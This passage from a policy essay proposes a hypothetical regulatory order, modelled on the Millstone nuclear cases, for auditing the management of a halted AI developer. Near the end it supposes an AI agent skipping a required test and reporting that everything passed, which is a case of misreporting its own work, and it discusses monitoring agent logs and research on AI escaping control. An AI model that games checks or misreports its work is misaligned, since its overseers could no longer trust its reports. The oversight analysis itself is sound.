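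Opinions also differ on whether outsiders can judge an AI company's safety culture. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) holds that auditors can assess it along with a developer's safety procedures, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's site visits as a precedent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against treating culture as a component that a company can install, because culture grows out of how people in an organization deal with one another and its elements do not reduce risk by predictable amounts. Millstone's history supports the warning, since the company had a reporting program for years while its managers punished people who reported problems. An order should therefore mainly test what managers did and use opinions about culture as supporting evidence.

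AI companies have promised little on safety culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers, and eight of them got 10 per cent or less for risk culture. The scores measure written policies, not behaviour. Commitments to let staff speak up varied widely, and Anthropic and G42 arguably made the strongest. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a government-commissioned report that found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies.

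### A hypothetical order

Suppose an AI developer with 3,000 staff released models without running the tests its own safety policy required, and managers silenced the employees who noticed. A regulator with powers no American agency has today orders the company to stop training and releasing new models, while existing services keep running.

The order in the table adapts the two Millstone orders of 1996, with changes where the nuclear cases exposed a weakness. It is inferred from those cases, and nobody has tested it. The company is invented, and all the numbers in the last column are illustrative.

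| Element | At Millstone | In the hypothetical order |
|---|---|---|
| Reference document | The design and licensing bases | The company's safety policy, internal rules and legal duties, as they stood on the date of each decision |
| The company's own review | All 88 safety-related or risk-important systems at Unit 3 | All 240 decisions to train, release or internally use a major model in the past two years, and all 150 written warnings from staff |
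| Sampled audit | 15 systems in depth | 80 decisions: the 20 most important, and 60 drawn at random from the rest |
| Interviews | 239 people, then 298 | 200 staff and contractors drawn at random, in each of two rounds six months apart, plus 50 people who have left |
| Case files | Every file that alleged retaliation, and many others | Every warning, and the pay, promotion and dismissal records of everyone who gave one |
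| Regulator's check on the verifier | About 12,000 hours on the Unit 3 engineering, but only 18 files on employee concerns | The regulator repeats 10 of the 80 audits, examines 10 other decisions and interviews 40 people itself |
| Public findings | Engineering findings online two business days after the company received them | Findings to the company and regulator together, and a public version within ten business days |
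| Exit condition | Performance that satisfied the NRC | A limited restart after both interview rounds and the audit; oversight ends after two satisfactory six-month periods of normal work |

The reference document comes first because the company could otherwise pass by rewriting its rules. The regulator would freeze the documents on the day of the halt and order the company to preserve its records. Any later change that weakened a rule would need the regulator's approval. Mowshowitz makes a related point about voluntary policies in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a pending event prompts the change.

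The AI developer would then review everything itself, as Northeast Nuclear did at Millstone. Because Northeast Nuclear declared its search at Unit 2 complete too early, the regulator would examine part of the developer's review before letting the audit begin.

The verifier would look for required safety steps that someone had skipped and warnings that nobody had answered. If the company's review had missed none of these faults in the random sample of 60, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that the review had missed them in at most nine of the 220 decisions outside the top 20. After one missed fault, the company would have to repeat its review of that type of decision. After three, it would have to start the whole review again. The NRC refused to set such triggers at Millstone because design reviews were too complex. Checking whether somebody ran a required test is usually simpler,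 so fixed triggers are more reasonable here.

Interviewers would ask about events, such as what happened the last time someone raised a safety problem. Asking whether people would report one is less useful, since everyone at Millstone said they would, even though many feared the consequences. If 20 of the 200 people interviewed described a warning that managers had ignored, the true share among the staff would probably lie between 7 and 15 per cent. A much smaller number of interviews would give a far less reliable estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about fifteen at Anthropic, though for a different question. If a tenth of the workforce had been mistreated, fifteen people chosen at random would have a one in five chance of including none of them.

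The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) contains several clauses that an order for a halted AI developer could reuse almost unchanged. It covered contractors as well as employees, required the company to answer every recommendation, and provided for a public meeting on the company's and the verifier's plans. It also let the director of the reactor office relax or rescind the order for good cause. An AI company's lawyers would invoke such a clause immediately, so the regulator should have to publish its reasons before relaxing or rescinding the order.

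The halt might last about nine months: two to prepare, two for the company's review, three for the audit and two for corrections and a decision. The first round of interviews would be in month two and the second in month eight. After the halt, the company could train models again but not release them, and the verifier would watch how managers behaved under commercial pressure. This stage answers the objection raised at Millstone that good conduct during a shutdown proves little about conduct afterwards.

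### Evidence that does not depend on the model

The strongest reason to think the method could transfer is that management failures leave their own evidence. Suppose a company's policy requires testing each model for hacking ability before release. An engineer writes on 3 March that nobody has run the test. Her manager closes the message without replying, the company releases the model on 20 March, and in April the manager moves her to another team.

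Even without a method for proving a model safe, a verifier can compare the policy, the test records, the release approval, and the engineer's message and personnel file. These records can show that the company broke its own rule and ignored a warning, even if the model turns out to be harmless. They can also show whether the company carried out the correction it later promised.

Retaliation is harder to establish, because the manager may have had another reason for moving her. Northeast Nuclear could not reach a conclusion in several such cases. So the verifier should also compare what happened to people who gave warnings with what happened to colleagues in similar jobs. This might reveal a pattern that can't be proved from any single file.

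AI developers probably have better records than Millstone did, since their staff work in systems that record the time of each message and code change. This is an inference, and managers can still give instructions in person. But access to internal documents has already proved useful in METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report.

Some developers already accept the principle of outside verification. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators working inside the company can follow decisions about how it builds and deploys models, speak directly to employees and verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. A halted company would have to give a regulator the same access, and could not withdraw it if the findings were unwelcome.

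Passing such a test would show that the company now follows its rules and listens to its staff. The company could still build a dangerous model, just as a well-run power company can misunderstand a new kind of corrosion.

### No equivalent of a plant's design documents

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no audit criteria that are universally accepted or detailed enough, and Cotra doubts that developers' safety claims are clear enough to verify. A verifier might confirm that a company had followed its policy without knowing whether the policy was adequate.

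Verifiers can judge the narrower question of organizational fitness by the company's own promises. If a company skipped a test it had promised to run, scientific disagreement about the test does not excuse the omission. The company's duties under employment and whistleblower law also apply regardless of the state of AI science.

This answer works poorly for a company that promised very little. Eight of 12 developers scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture, so some would have almost no written commitments on it to break. The regulator would have to add a short list of minimum duties, such as answering every safety warning in writing and naming the person who approved each release. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) have proposed a system of safety documentation and accountability for frontier developers that draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.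 These duties would help future verifiers, but a regulator could not fairly fault a company for conduct that predated them.

### Nobody to check the checker

No AI regulator has enough experienced inspectors to check a verifier's work as the NRC did at Millstone. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, quoted a White House official who said that the companies understood what the government's voluntary framework required and were "not 12-year-olds." Henry Papadatos, director of the AI safety organization SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' openness was welcome but depended on goodwill.

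Outside evaluators cannot show by themselves that a halted AI developer is fit to resume. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, he cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station in banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. He is right about authority, because METR can only publish its findings or leave, whereas a bank supervisor has the backing of a government.

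The number of inspectors needed is less of an obstacle than it looks. The NRC spent 12,000 hours on the Unit 3 audit, less than a year's work for seven people. A regulator could begin with perhaps 20 people, including investigators and employment lawyers as well as AI specialists, and handle one halted company at a time. The figure of 20 is a guess based on the Millstone hours, and it excludes the legal staff needed to defend the order in court. A team that small would struggle if two large developers failed at the same time.

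### Few verifiers, with close ties to the industry

The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them, and many own shares in those companies. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face was married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also left to join METR. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them.

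Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit and that other team members disclose theirs. They would allow a developer's recent employees to do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor as dependent on a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees, but this limit may be impractical for AI because there are so few frontier developers.

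An audit of management also needs fewer AI specialists than an audit of models. Little Harbor's team included an employment lawyer. Law firms, forensic accountants and safety investigators could do much of the equivalent work at an AI company, with a few technical experts to judge whether a warning made sense. The firms would have commercial conflicts of their own, since large ones want AI companies as clients.

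Conflicts of interest that come from payment are easier to fix than those that come from friendship. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under the hypothetical order, the halted company would pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose and pay the verifier. Brundage and colleagues want progress toward such alternatives by the end of 2026.

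### Secrecy

At Millstone, anyone could read the auditors' findings online, but an AI company's records contain trade secrets, security details and information that could help criminals. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the conclusions of the six METR evaluators it had let in. Yet because of the company's redactions, readers had to take much of the reasoning in METR's November assessment on trust.

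How much a company needs to hide depends on the question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. It states that, except where it explicitly notes otherwise, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. Companies should likewise need to hide little in most findings about management. For example, a finding that "managers closed 14 of 150 warnings without an answer" would not help competitors train a model.

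The regulator would read everything and decide what to remove from the public version. The verifier would list the omissions and say which conclusions depended on them, as METR does. Protecting employees' privacy is harder. In a team of six, colleagues could easily guess who had complained about a skipped test, and publishing the case might cause the retaliation that the order was meant to prevent. Some of the most important cases would have to stay confidential, so the public would still know less than Millstone's neighbours did.

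### A halt that outlasts the technology

Millstone Unit 3 was shut down for 27 months and Davis-Besse for 25. AI changes much more than a reactor does in that time. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's central estimate implies that Anthropic's models made about as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier rate. At that pace, a company halted for two years would miss about four years of progress at the earlier rate. Many of its staff would leave, and less careful competitors might take its place. Governments would then be tempted to end the halt early, or never to order one.

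Much of the time at Millstone went to engineering. An order that dealt only with management could be faster, so the hypothetical one takes nine months, though even that would probably span more than one generation of models. But workers who have seen a colleague punished need time to find out whether the new managers mean what they say. Deborah Katz asked for six months of passing grades at Millstone, and there would be a case for asking the same of an AI developer.

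Evidence also goes out of date faster. An audit of how the company approved releases in January may describe a process that no longer exists by September. Brundage and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. The verifier could keep its findings useful by focusing on responsibilities that outlast any one model, such as who may waive a test and who must answer a warning. It would have to repeat its other checks after the restart.

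The threat of competitors catching up is harder to address. An order halting one AI developer does not slow its competitors. When a reactor closed, its customers could buy electricity elsewhere, and this did not lead anyone to learn how to build a more dangerous plant. A regulator could reduce the competitive pressure by applying the same minimum rules to every large developer, but those rules would not cover foreign companies.

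### When fewer people do the work

Interviews worked at Millstone because people did the work and knew what had happened. This is becoming less true at AI developers. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's October report on the company's securities filing. Anthropic estimated that month, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, but if an AI agent skips a test and reports that everything passed, there may be no employee who knows.

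AI agents also produce detailed logs, which a verifier can sample. In the hypothetical case, the verifier might take 500 alerts that the company's monitors raised about agents' behaviour and check whether a person read, understood and acted on each one. That would test management even where AI did the work. The interviews could concentrate on the people who supervise agents, and the verifier could speak to all of them if there were few enough.

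Logs are weaker evidence than they seem, however. Anthropic's first search of its own logs missed one of the summer's security incidents. No team of people can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so the verifier would need AI tools to find the important ones. If it used the halted company's models, it would depend on the systems whose supervision was in doubt. It could use another developer's model, but that would give a competitor's product access to the company's secrets unless the verifier could run it on isolated computers.

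This objection has the least satisfactory answer of the six, and it will become more serious as AI takes over more of the work. At Millstone, a frightened engineer could eventually tell an outsider what was missing from the files. A company whose AI agents do most of the research may have no such witness, in which case its verifier would depend almost entirely on records that the company's own systems created.
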